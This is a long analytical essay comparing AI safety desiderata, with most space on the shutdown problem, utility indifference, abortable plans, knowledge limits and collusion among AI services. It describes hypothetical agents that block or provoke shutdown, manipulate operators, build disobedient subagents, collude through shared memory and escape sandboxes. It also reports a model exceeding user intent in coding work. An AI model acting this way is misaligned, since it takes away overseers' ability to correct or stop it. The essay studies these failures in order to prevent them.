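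The *shutdown problem* is a much smaller version of this, in which the only form of correction is a shutdown button. The designer has one utility function for normal work, $U_N$, which may be mistaken, and another, $U_S$, which rewards shutting down. The designer has to combine them into a single function, $U$, that meets five conditions.

| Condition on $U$ | How a car-painting robot might behave without it |
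|---|---|
| 1. It gives an incentive to shut down after a press | The robot goes on painting |
| 2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press | The robot hides the button or talks the operator out of pressing it |
| 3. It gives no incentive to cause a press | The robot behaves alarmingly so that somebody stops it |
| 4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too | The robot stops, but the sprayers it built carry on |
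| 5. Otherwise the agent maximises $U_N$ | The robot never paints anything |

A solution that met the five conditions would not produce all four behaviours. A robot could leave its shutdown button alone and still lie about unrelated matters, such as the price of paint. The conditions also don't directly require it to repair a button that breaks by accident.

Soares and colleagues rejected two obvious answers. One is to subtract points for deceiving the programmers or blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain by misleading the programmers, so it would search for ways that the definition of deception had missed. Even if the designers expect that search to fail, they have built a system that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compared the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

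The other approach is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to listen to people. But an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and is unsure what produces it, might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who wanted to turn it off to stop the drugging. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers a dispute about this approach between MIRI and CHAI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. It imagines an AI programmed to serve human preferences that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure only about the colour, so nothing people taught it about colour would save them. Taylor and colleagues similarly noted that the usual incentives return as soon as such a system becomes confidently wrong.

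### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues analysed a toy model in which the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The simplest $U$ equals $U_N$ if the programmers don't press the button and gives a fixed score for shutting down if they do.

To see the trouble with a fixed score, suppose that painting is worth 10 points and the chance of a press is 50%. The robot can give up 1 point's worth of painting to block the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or to provoke the operators, which raises it to 90%. These are its expected scores:

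| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **6** | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | **15** | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The robot does best by leaving the button alone only in the middle row, where a press is worth exactly as much as painting. That balance won't last. If the robot finds cheaper paint and its work becomes worth 20 points, the 10 points for shutting down are too few, and the robot again does better by blocking the button.

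*Utility indifference*, a technique that Armstrong devised, recalculates the score so that the two cases stay equal. In the version that Soares and colleagues examined,

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};a_1]$$

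Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the agent's two actions and $o$ is what it observes between them. The correction $f$ adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

Suppose $U_S$ gives 2 points for shutting down. If the robot leaves the button alone, $f = 10 - 2 = 8$, and the robot expects 10 points with or without a press. If it blocks the button or provokes a press, its painting is worth only 9 points, so $f = 7$ and it expects 9 points either way. It therefore won't give up any painting to change the chance of a press. When its painting becomes worth 20 points, $f$ rises to 18. After a press, $f$ no longer depends on anything the robot does, so the robot maximises $U_S$ and shuts down.

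### Where indifference fails

The same correction makes the agent careless about the machines it builds. Suppose the robot is designing automatic sprayers, and making them obey the button would lower its painting score by 0.01 points. If they don't obey it, $U_S$ gives a score of −1,000.

| Sprayers | $U_N$ without a press | $U_S$ after a press | $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the button | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
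| Ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The robot builds the sprayers that ignore the button. However harshly $U_S$ punishes this, $f$ refunds the punishment in full.

Soares and colleagues illustrated the second failure with an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected value of $U_N$ without a press would be 10, and $f$ would raise the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 either way. If an existing arm pressed the button after heads, the agent would have an incentive to remove it.

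An agent that couldn't reach its shutdown button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that the programmers would press the button. In effect, it acts as if nobody will ever press the button, while getting the programmers to press it to remove the outcomes it dislikes.

| Condition | Does utility indifference meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Shut down after a press | Yes |
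| 2. No incentive to prevent a press | No; the agent removes an arm that would press the button after good news |
| 3. No incentive to cause a press | No; it builds an arm that presses the button after bad news |
| 4. Subagents obey too | No; it won't pay anything for this |
| 5. Otherwise maximise $U_N$ | Formally, but as an agent that never expects a press |

Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might repair the second and third conditions. The agent would consider what it would have earned if nobody had pressed the button *after tails*. That amount is zero, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. The fourth condition looked harder to repair. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the problem with sprayers, but leads the agent to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

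Part of the difficulty is that conditions 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that works exactly like a $U_N$ maximiser won't use any resources on obedient sprayers, while one that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. Nobody had said how much of its resources an agent should be willing to use to preserve that behaviour.

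### Later designs

The problem extends beyond one formula. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems about agents that satisfy some seemingly innocuous conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. Thornley also thinks the theorems can guide the search for a solution, since a designer can look for a condition to drop.

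One candidate is *completeness*, which means that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a press at noon and a press in the evening, with ten cars painted in either case. If the evening press came with an eleventh car, the agent would prefer it and so have a reason to delay the press. An agent with incomplete preferences could have no preference between noon and evening, whether either came with ten cars or eleven, and still prefer eleven cars to ten when the time of the press is fixed. It may be hard to train a system to have such a gap in its preferences and still work competently.

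Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) focuses on training. A system that has only partly learned its intended goal may have an incentive to avoid further updates, because most goals are more likely to be achieved if the system keeps pursuing them. A corrigible goal, in Hudson's sense, gives the system no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. On this view, corrigibility matters before training is finished, because without it the system might never learn the right goal.

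A more radical approach drops the third condition and makes the agent seek shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposed AIs whose only final goal is shutdown. In Conitzer's version, the AI also has a secondary objective, such as helping people, to pursue if it can't shut itself down. It works inside two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak and has a simple, reliable shutdown button outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it.

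An AI with any ability that would worry its designers should be able to open the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a public website that shuts the AI down after a single visit. If the AI gained unrestricted access to the web, it could immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down, and would have no reason to do anything else there. To detect an AI that was becoming able to manipulate people, the designers could use puzzles about what other people believe, as long as the puzzles were easier than manipulation.

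The obvious objection is the one behind the third condition. An AI that can't reach the button might threaten people until they press it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this. Conitzer lists other ways it could go wrong:

- The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, or first build other AIs to make sure that it stays off.
- If its goal is only to press the button, it may find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it again and again.
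- After a shutdown, the operators may simply strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, until the safeguard no longer means anything.
- People might come to depend on an AI that then works out how to switch itself off.

The proposal's main attraction is that the AI has no reason to avoid the trap, whereas an agent facing an ordinary trip wire does. Conitzer's third problem applies to any off-switch, because operators may not recognise when to use it or may not want to lose what the system gives them.

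### Stopping the plan as well as the agent

Even a perfectly obedient agent may leave something dangerous running, such as self-replicating nanomachines that it built to paint a car. If there are 1,024 of them when the agent stops and they double every hour, there will be more than a million after ten hours.

Yudkowsky's *Abortable plans* (2016) defines an *abortable plan* as one that the operators can readily switch to having very little net impact. The AI prepares for this in advance, for example by building every nanomachine, including any copies, to destroy itself on command. Whenever the operators give the order, the AI's actions so far and the abort procedure should together have minimal impact.

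The requirement that plans be abortable goes further than the fourth condition of 2015, which covers subagents and successors. An abortable plan must also include a way to stop processes that aren't agents and can't respond to a shutdown button, such as a fire or a chemical reaction. The definition depends on an impact measure, so it inherits the problems of those measures. Some tasks may also have stages at which there is no low-impact way to stop, such as when a bridge is half demolished.

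Soares and colleagues reached the same question by asking what shutting down should mean. If an agent constructing a building stopped all its machinery at once, it could endanger people nearby. If it instead had to take down everything it had started, parts of it would have to keep running for hours or days.

The 2022 principle of "shutdownability/abortability" in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* combines the two requirements. The machine must let its operators switch it off, and all its designs and strategies must contain off-switches that work individually and together. This is meant to prevent cases like an animated broom animating other brooms that nobody can stop. The entry assumes that the basic shutdown-button problem has been solved but gives no solution, and Soares and colleagues had failed to find one.

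### Resources and the reversed hierarchy

The MIRI eight cover shutdown under "averting instrumental incentives", together with deception of the operators and competition for scarce resources. Taylor and colleagues hoped for a general method that would remove many such incentives at once, including ones nobody had foreseen. They wanted a system whose operators can switch its objective, and which

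1. has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch,
2. has an incentive to preserve its ability to switch in future, and
3. has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switching mechanism.

The third requirement has no direct counterpart among the five conditions of 2015. It rules out the agent with the coin, which acts as if nobody will press its button. Taylor and colleagues knew of no design that met all three requirements, but hoped that such a design might also produce a system with no incentive to change how much computing power it has.

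Yudkowsky's ban on acquiring more resources than the car-painting job needs is hard to apply because it is unclear how much the job needs. A robot with enough paint for twenty cars can still make success slightly more likely by collecting a spare tin, so the ban works only if the robot is also a mild optimizer. Drexler's limits on resources avoid this problem because someone other than the AI service decides how much it gets.

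Concrete Problems has no item on shutdown or on acquiring resources. It mentions shutdown only briefly, under side effects. The penalty on empowerment proposed there would also discourage some kinds of influence.

In 2016, corrigibility was a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives. By 2022 it was the heading of the whole list, and averting instrumental incentives was no longer an entry. The two arrangements conflict less than they seem to, because by then "corrigibility" covered most of what makes an imperfect machine less dangerous, not just how it responds to correction.

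Each sense of "corrigible" includes systems that the other excludes. A broom that stops as soon as someone presses its button is corrigible in the narrow sense, even if it has already flooded the workshop. A broom with a five-minute task and little effect on its surroundings has many of the properties on the 2022 list, but it might still lock the door for those five minutes to keep anyone from reaching the button. Small tasks leave a system little use for extra resources, and to that extent the 2022 list can omit a general entry on instrumental incentives. It still needs a separate entry on the off-switch, because even a small task gives a system a reason to stay on.

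### The hard problem of corrigibility

All these items might follow from one idea. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers do. It would think that it is incomplete, that they may have made mistakes in building it, and that doing something large or strange without asking would be dangerous. It would also welcome correction from outside.

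The separate items seem to follow from the agent suspecting a flaw in its own design. Such an agent has a reason to keep its effects small, since a flaw does less damage in a small plan. It should distrust a plan with an extraordinarily high score, because the score may come from the flaw. It should also build off-switches into whatever it makes.

Ordinary uncertainty does not produce this attitude. If an agent believes that its programmers hold information about its goal, the most efficient way to get that information may be to take the programmers apart and study them at the molecular level. It would then update its beliefs and carry on without them. Solving the hard problem requires an agent that allows for mistakes in the formula by which it learns from its programmers. Taylor and colleagues noted that listing the possible flaws and averaging over them doesn't produce such an agent, because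 the list may be flawed too.

Arbital suggests that the central idea could be simple, at least compared with human values. Aliens who wanted a corrigible AI might need the same principle, and so might an AI building another AI. It might therefore be possible to train an AI in this principle by having it imagine making errors while building a smaller AI, work out how it would want that AI to behave, and apply the lesson to itself.

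The main objection is that the central principle is hard to test. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then reconsider the principle when it is more intelligent and reach extreme conclusions. Arbital therefore recommends keeping the specific safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, and using the central principle as a backup.

The 2022 text adds that a machine might do surprising things to be corrigible, which would not help its operators much. Its engineers also think that anyone who could trust a machine with such a deep idea should be building something more ambitious than a limited AI. These objections seem decisive against relying on the principle alone, but they are much weaker against using it to look for gaps in a list, which people can do without building it into a machine.

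### Do existing systems avoid shutdown?

Conitzer cites some experimental support for the basic argument from agents trained to play games out of curiosity. They avoided dying even when death only sent them back to the start, because the start had become too familiar to be interesting. Nobody had rewarded them for surviving, so their incentive to survive was instrumental, though a game character's death is very different from an operator's decision to stop a program.

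People disagree about what the theory predicts for language models. According to an Arbital passage that appears in the discussion of *why corrigibility is hard and important* (2025), an AI needs only a fairly modest level of understanding to become dangerous. Once it realises that it runs on a computer and can't act after shutdown, it should by default start looking for ways to prevent shutdown. A commenter replied that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, seemed to meet these criteria, and asked whether anyone really expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement.

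The comment is a fair challenge to the claim that understanding alone is enough. It is weaker evidence against the coffee argument, which is about systems that choose actions for their effect on a lasting goal. A chat model may have no goal that outlasts the conversation, or its training may have taught it to accept being replaced. It may also have no realistic way to prevent its retirement, in which case its good behaviour is little evidence about its incentives.

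Resistance would also be ambiguous. Conitzer notes that a language model's output depends on more than its prompt. A model previously trained or instructed to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown to finish a task, even after a clear request to shut down quickly. This could look like self-preservation. An experimenter could distinguish the two by removing the unfinished task or stating that shutdown takes priority over it. If the model then stopped without trouble, conflicting instructions would be the better explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the system fails the first condition if it does not stop when the operator needs it to.

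| List | Accepting shutdown and correction | No incentive to cause shutdown | Repairing safety measures | Corrigible subagents and successors | Abortable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Same | Same | Same | Same | Absent as an item; obedient subagents are a part of it |
| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; a shutdown utility function appears as a refinement of "safe impact measure" | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent as an item; appears as a refinement of "safe impact measure" |
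| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MIRI eight | Part of "averting instrumental incentives" | Part of "averting instrumental incentives" | Absent | Absent as an item; preserving the ability to switch objectives comes closest | Absent |
| Services list | Absent; "human oversight" does part of the work | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Shutdown is part of "shutdownability/abortability"; other correction is absent as an item | Part of "shutdownability/abortability" | Absent | Off-switches in subagents are part of "shutdownability/abortability" | Part of "shutdownability/abortability" |

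| List | Not deceiving operators | Averting instrumental incentives | Not seeking unneeded resources | Hard problem of corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Same | Absent as an item; corrigibility is a part of it | Absent | Absent as an item; the paper names it as an ideal |
| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; "epistemic-only hypotheticals" covers plans to persuade the programmers | Absent | Absent as an item; the introduction to the list requires it | Absent |
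| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent | Absent; empowerment penalties come closest | Absent |
| MIRI eight | Part of "averting instrumental incentives" | Same | Part of "averting instrumental incentives" | Absent as an item; a possible means to "averting instrumental incentives" |
| Services list | Absent; optimising advice for its results given acceptance does part of the work | Absent | Absent as an item; "bounded resources and time" is a means to it | Absent |
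| 2022 corrigibility principles | Absent as an item; legibility and behaviorism do part of the work | Absent as an item; shutdownability is a part of it | Absent as an item; taskishness and low impact do part of the work | Same, as the sixteenth entry, which the text advises against building in |

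## Limits on knowledge, domain and self-modification

Several items on the lists rely on restricting what the system is, what it knows or what it can change about itself, while leaving its goal alone. For example, a machine that cannot model its operators in any detail cannot work out how to persuade them not to switch it off, whatever its goal. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, summed up this approach as "don't run the search". The alternative is to let the system search and then make sure that it finds the right answer.

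He also gave two reasons why such limits are hard to impose. First, more knowledge and ability help with almost any goal, so the system has an incentive to get around the limit. Second, a general system has no separate modules for cars and planes that builders could set to different levels. If it has learned enough mechanics to design a car engine, it has learned much of what it needs to design an aircraft engine.

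### Known algorithms

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* distinguishes three types of task AGI that are limited by design: oracles, which only answer questions, known-algorithm AIs and "behaviorist genies". Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes the second type as an AI built from algorithms that people understand, which does not modify itself extensively. It might get its power from a very large computing cluster, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Such a design forgoes whatever the AI could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that gain would be, which is one reason MIRI did not restrict its research to these designs.

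An AI that cannot edit its own code might still build a better reasoner outside itself, just as people, who cannot rewrite their own brains, built calculators to do arithmetic differently. Intending to build an AI that does not improve itself is therefore not enough to get one. Its builders would have to supervise it constantly or make sure that the way it thinks is close to the way it would prefer to think.

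Paul Christiano objected that self-modification is not a separate category. AI systems already help people design AI systems, and he saw no significant extra difficulty in letting this year's systems help design next year's, provided researchers can control this year's. A reply cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that improved itself to some extent, though Lenat had to handle every problem of control himself. On this view, AI will speed up the design of AI without helping anyone control it. Christiano accepted that control research might be harder to check than capability research, but he did not accept that AI would be no help with it at all.

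The category's boundary is also unclear. Another commenter asked about an agent that starts with one set of learned features and gradually trains itself on better ones. The reply to Christiano had counted ordinary neural-network training as harmless, as long as people still understood what was happening. By that test, a modern language model has known algorithms only in a weak sense, because its developers know how they trained it but little about what it learned.

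### Leaving other minds out

A behaviorist genie models minds only in ways that its builders have explicitly allowed. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talk of inner mental states. Arbital describes several dangers of modeling minds in detail. The AI could use the models to manipulate its programmers, and understanding minds would make it easier for the AI to improve its own. A sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might also be conscious, in which case running or deleting it would wrong somebody. Yudkowsky calls this *mindcrime*.

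*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* (2022) describes a threat from hostile aliens that may not exist. The machine considers whether such aliens have built a box around it and will give it the worst possible score unless it writes its solution in a way that influences its operators. Other principles should stop this attack from being lethal, but a machine that never thinks about aliens cannot receive the threat.

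The principle of unpersonhood applies a similar worry to the machine itself, which must have no conscious experience. The text gives a moral reason, that it would be wrong to build a conscious being on these terms, and does not claim that consciousness would make the machine less safe. Nobody knows how to check whether a machine meets this condition. If any sufficiently capable mind is conscious, no useful machine could meet it. Builders might be able to leave consciousness out if it depends on a particular mechanism, such as a system modelling its own modelling. The principle of behaviorism is also needed, because a machine that is not conscious could still run a conscious simulation.

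Arbital outlines two ways to build a behaviorist genie. The first is an AI that detects when a problem becomes a question about minds and switches to an approved, simplified kind of model. This needs a reliable test for computations that are definitely not people. The test may reject many harmless computations, but it has to pass enough of them for the AI to function. The second is a known-algorithm AI whose human monitors must approve each new subject and never approve the subject of minds. If the AI opened a new subject every second and each check took a minute, sixty people would have to be checking at once.

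Even a well-enforced ban may not remove the knowledge. *Epistemic exclusion* asks how to build an AI that never learns what is in your basement, and warns that the AI might construct something that is technically not a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. Another example on the page is a good mathematician who must never know whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to forget, or at least never apply here, the rule that a number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9, and would also have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that, against distant superintelligences, making the AI resistant to exploitation is more practical than stopping it from thinking about them.

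In a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Christiano made two further objections. He thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also thought that an AI that was safe only until it began to think about people must have something deeply wrong with it, which would cause trouble anyway. The second objection has less force for a system built in a hurry, whose builders already assume that something is wrong with it. The first is hard to answer, because an AI that knows nothing about minds might design a molecular tool but would be a poor translator and would often misread its instructions.

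### One flipped sign away

If a machine had a complete and correct account of human values, $V$, it would know exactly which outcomes people would hate most, and a single error could turn it from maximising $V$ to maximising $-V$. Yudkowsky therefore proposed in *hyperexistential separation* (2017) that an AI's design should be far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death. The principle appears in the 2022 list as "design-space anti-optimization separation".

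The following table compares $V$ with $T$, a score for putting a strawberry on a plate. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | $V$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberry on the plate, nothing else changes | 1 | 1 |
| No strawberry, nothing else changes | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody dies, no strawberry | −1,000 | 0 |
| A fate worse than death, no strawberry | −1,000,000 | 0 |

A machine that maximises $-V$ chooses the last row, while one that maximises $-T$ ranks the last three rows equally and could just leave the plate empty. The separation also limits blackmail, because the worst threat against the strawberry machine is an empty plate.

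The principle doesn't make a reversed machine safe. If the strawberry machine also has an impact penalty, and the error reverses that too, the machine will seek large effects and may kill everyone, though it will still have no particular reason to pick the outcome people fear most.

### Improvement outside the agent

Drexler arrives at limits by a different route, through the way people develop software. His model begins with AI research itself, which consists of tasks such as choosing data, designing systems, training them and testing them. AI can take over these tasks one at a time. The model can be followed through a single service, such as translation from Dutch to Korean:

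1. Somebody decides that the service is worth having, and development services propose designs and training data.
2. Other services train candidate systems and test them against one another.
3. The developers release one version, which then stays fixed. It translates each document as a separate job and does not learn from it.
4. Users' corrections go back to the developers, who use them to train the next version.

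Better tools for training and testing can help produce still better tools. This recursive improvement might become very fast, but it does not require any product to rewrite itself. Drexler argues that this amounts to general intelligence because a set of services that can develop any new service on request can eventually do any task, even if no single service can.

The model depends on separating learning from competence, which people rarely do because they learn on the job. Self-driving cars show how the two can be separated. If 10,000 cars each drive 50 miles a day, a central system can learn from half a million miles of driving daily and send every car the same tested update. No car needs to learn by itself, and the developers know which version is on the road.

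This separation resembles the ban on self-modification in known-algorithm designs, but it gives up much less than a ban that rules out improvement altogether. Drexler still allows improvement, but moves it where people can inspect the results. He also doesn't require anyone to understand the algorithms.

Drexler expects hard optimization to limit what a service can do, which conflicts with the idea of mild optimization. His argument applies to objectives that are bounded in space, time and scope and that penalize resource use and effects outside the task. Long-term schemes waste resources under such an objective. Similarly, developers who compress a translation model to fit on a phone leave little room for skills that don't help with translation. The argument is sound if the objective includes all the relevant penalties, but hard optimization will exploit any omission, which is why Yudkowsky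 wanted mild optimization.

### Domaining and specialisation

Under the 2022 principle of *domaining*, the machine learns only what its task requires, keeps fields of knowledge separate and searches mostly within one field at a time. The text's term for this is "epistemic whitelisting", meaning the whitelisting principle applied to knowledge. In its example, a machine designing a tool to manipulate molecules should not reason about its operators at the same time. Each field may be harmless alone, but a machine that combines them might design a tool that its operators will predictably misuse.

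Drexler's specialisation limits the job a system does, so it doesn't give the same protection as domaining, which limits what goes into the system's thinking. A translation service that knows psychology and chemistry is specialised as long as it only translates, but it violates domaining because it may draw on both subjects to translate one sentence. Drexler has no objection to that, since he treats restricted knowledge as optional.

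Domaining gives more protection than specialisation if a machine acquires a bad goal, because a domained machine lacks the knowledge to pursue it cleverly. A specialised translation service that began to pursue its own goal would already know a great deal about people. But domaining is harder to achieve, because so much knowledge carries over between fields.

The task-AGI list has a narrower restriction on thinking, which Yudkowsky called "epistemic-only hypotheticals". If someone asks how the AI might in principle paint all cars pink, the AI should answer without running a planning process that tries to persuade the programmers to paint things pink. A planner that treats the question as an order could, for example, answer by describing the plan so attractively that the programmers carry it out.

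### Collusion

If services check one another's work, they might also cover for one another. Drexler argues that this is easy to prevent, even among superintelligent oracles, because collusion is fragile. A proposer with a misleading plan needs the silence of every critic who could expose it. His conditions for breaking up such arrangements are these:

- The systems differ in their abilities, knowledge and roles.
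- Several systems compete to propose solutions.
- Several others compete to find flaws in the proposals.
- The critics have no memory of earlier rounds.

Memory matters because collusion usually depends on reciprocity. A critic that earns a point for exposing a flaw might leave it unreported if the proposer were likely to return the favour later. If neither system retains any record of the exchange, the proposer has no basis for returning the favour.

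Differences between systems matter because they make errors and loyalties independent. Suppose each of five critics has a 60% chance of reporting a particular deception. If they are independent, the chance that none reports it is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If they are identically trained copies that all respond the same way, the chance is 40%, however many there are. Copies might not need memory to collude either, since each can predict what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Drexler's case for non-collusion is therefore good for a group of dissimilar systems and much weaker for a company that runs the same model in every role.

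### Modelling people to protect them

Drexler wants systems with predictive models of human approval that can predict in detail what people would object to. This conflicts with behaviorism, under which the 2022 engineers want a machine that is unable to make such predictions.

Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed this choice at length on Arbital. Christiano proposed modifying any safe task AGI so that, whenever the original would consult a human, the new version does so only with a small probability and otherwise predicts the answer and acts on it. If the original asks 100 questions a day, the new version might ask one. He claimed that the new version would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or the original would have failed too. The most important predictions also seemed easy to him, because an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to know that users don't want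 instructions that kill them.

Yudkowsky thought that a system could correctly predict a person's approval and still kill them. Among a vast number of possible proposals, there may be one that would kill the person but that they would approve by mistake. A system that searches for proposals the person would approve will find it. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if plans were optimised to escape a classifier of objectionable instructions, but thought such optimisation should never happen.

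The disagreement narrows a good deal if the approval model only checks plans made elsewhere, which also suits the separation principle. A single sign error would make a planner that maximises predicted approval maximise disapproval instead, while a reversed veto would let bad plans through but not search for them. The 2022 text allows crude models of the operators, provided that the machine doesn't use them in unrelated work. A system that designs molecular tools could then hold no information about people, with detailed information about them kept in a separate service that does no design work.

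### Objections and Drexler's second look

The main commercial objection to services is that agents will be more useful. An agent can remember a customer's business and manage a month-long project, while a customer who uses twenty services has to coordinate them. Drexler replied that AI systems create value only by performing tasks, and that services can perform the same tasks with more opportunities for competition and checking. He also saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. A firm can use AI to speed up its design work and still decide for itself what to build.

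Another objection is that the services together might behave as one large agent. Drexler answered that competing providers do not form a single agent with a single goal. Suppose three services rank three plans as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. By majority vote they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so no scoring of the plans matches their collective choices, even though each service is consistent.

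This is correct but only slightly reassuring, since rival companies can overfish a sea without any agreement between them. Drexler largely conceded the point. He argued that services that attract resources will spread, so the whole system may come to act as if it sought resources, much as a plant grows towards light. He called such tendencies "tropisms" and wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed further study.

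In 2023 Drexler reviewed his report in light of large language models. He thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from what he expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services. He concluded instead that generality makes specialisation easier, because one general model could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and developers adapted it to each role with further training or a suitable prompt.

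He also conceded that language models significantly weakened his argument that a single general agent would be very complicated to build. General agents looked easier to develop than he had thought, and he expected people to build them even though he still knew of no persuasive argument for their superior value. Language models have no goals of their own, he wrote, but they can readily play the part of a system that does. However, models of human approval now existed, and he noted that communication between models and lasting memory were both strictly optional.

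Language models also conflict with the 2022 principle of behaviorism. They are trained to predict what people write, so much of what they learn is how to model people. A builder who wanted to follow the principle would have to start from a different kind of system.

### General agents in narrow roles

Some of Drexler's safeguards become weaker if one general model can fill many roles. Unlike a narrow translation service, which has few abilities outside its task, a general agent in a narrow role still has all its other abilities, and only its training, instructions and external restrictions keep it within that role.

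Suppose a developer tests a hundred copies of a general agent at once. Each is meant to work alone, but the copies find a folder that all of them can write to. They have the same training and task, and the folder gives them a shared memory.

Collusion in such a group would show that Drexler's conditions are harder to secure than he suggests, but it would not refute his argument, because the group does not meet those conditions. A designer may be able to choose whether models communicate, but preventing communication still requires finding and closing every channel the models could use.

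The same case shows a gap in the separation of development from deployment, which protects users from untested products. If the agents broke out of the test and attacked another company's computers, the victims would not be users. Development therefore needs a strong sandbox too, and separating trials from releases protects outsiders less as the system under test becomes more capable.

Drexler wrote that developers can keep a system to its task without formally defining the task, and this is true of translation. Unlike a translation system, a general agent with access to tools needs to recognise where its permission ends. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model sometimes went beyond what users intended in coding work, which suggests that agents do not always recognise this limit. Giving a general agent a bounded role is therefore a weaker safeguard than using a service that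 can do only one job.

### Why two lists have no such limits

Neither MIRI's list of eight nor the list of five in "Concrete Problems" includes a limit on what a system knows or whether it may modify itself. Taylor and colleagues built the MIRI agenda around two approaches, specifying the right objective and tolerating errors in it. Both concern what the system is trying to do. A limit on knowledge would also fail their long-term standard, because it stops working once the system discovers what it was meant not to know.

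Amodei and colleagues left out such limits for a simpler reason: their example, a cleaning robot, could not simulate a person or redesign itself. Their closest proposal is adversarial blinding, in which designers hide from a system how it earns its reward.

| List | No self-modification | Development separate from deployment | Domaining | No collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
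| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; the introduction to the list forbids self-improvement beyond the task's needs | Absent; known-algorithm AIs come closest | Absent | Absent |
| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent | Absent; adversarial blinding comes closest | Absent |
| MIRI eight | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Services list | Part of "development kept separate from deployment" | Same | "Restricted knowledge and domain" is a part of it, as an optional control | Same |
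| 2022 corrigibility principles | Absent; behaviorism does part of the work | Absent | Same | Absent |

| List | Behaviorism | Epistemic-only hypotheticals | Unpersonhood | Anti-optimization separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent; the ban on manipulation does part of the work | Absent | Absent |
| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; the companion page names behaviorist genies as a type of task AGI | Same | Absent | Absent |
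| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MIRI eight | Absent | Absent; averting instrumental incentives does part of the work | Absent | Absent |
| Services list | Absent; predictive models of human approval conflict with it | Absent; optimising advice for its results given acceptance does part of the work | Absent | Absent |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Same | Absent; separate questioners come closest | Same | Same |

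## Which items are shared, merged or found in one list only

The six lists cover 39 separate properties. The most widely covered, accepting shutdown and correction, appears in some form on four lists. Only low impact and mild optimization appear as the same item on three lists.

In the table below, "part" means that a list includes the whole property inside another item, and "part\*" means that it includes only some of the property. For example, the 2022 principles require an off-switch but have no item on letting operators change the machine's goal. A dash means that the list lacks the property, even if another item happens to help with it. The strict count includes only "same", and the loose count adds both kinds of "part". Neither count includes "means", because a technique is different from the goal it serves.

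| Property | 2015 | Task-AGI | Concrete Problems | MIRI | Services | 2022 | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low impact | – | Same | Means | Same | – | Same | 3 | 3 |
| Taskishness | – | – | – | – | Same | Same | 2 | 2 |
| Mild optimization | – | Same | – | Same | – | Same | 3 | 3 |
| Bounded utilities and probabilities | – | – | Means | – | – | Same | 1 | 1 |
| Myopia | – | – | – | – | – | Same | 1 | 1 |
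| Ambiguity identification | – | Same | Part\* | Same | – | – | 2 | 3 |
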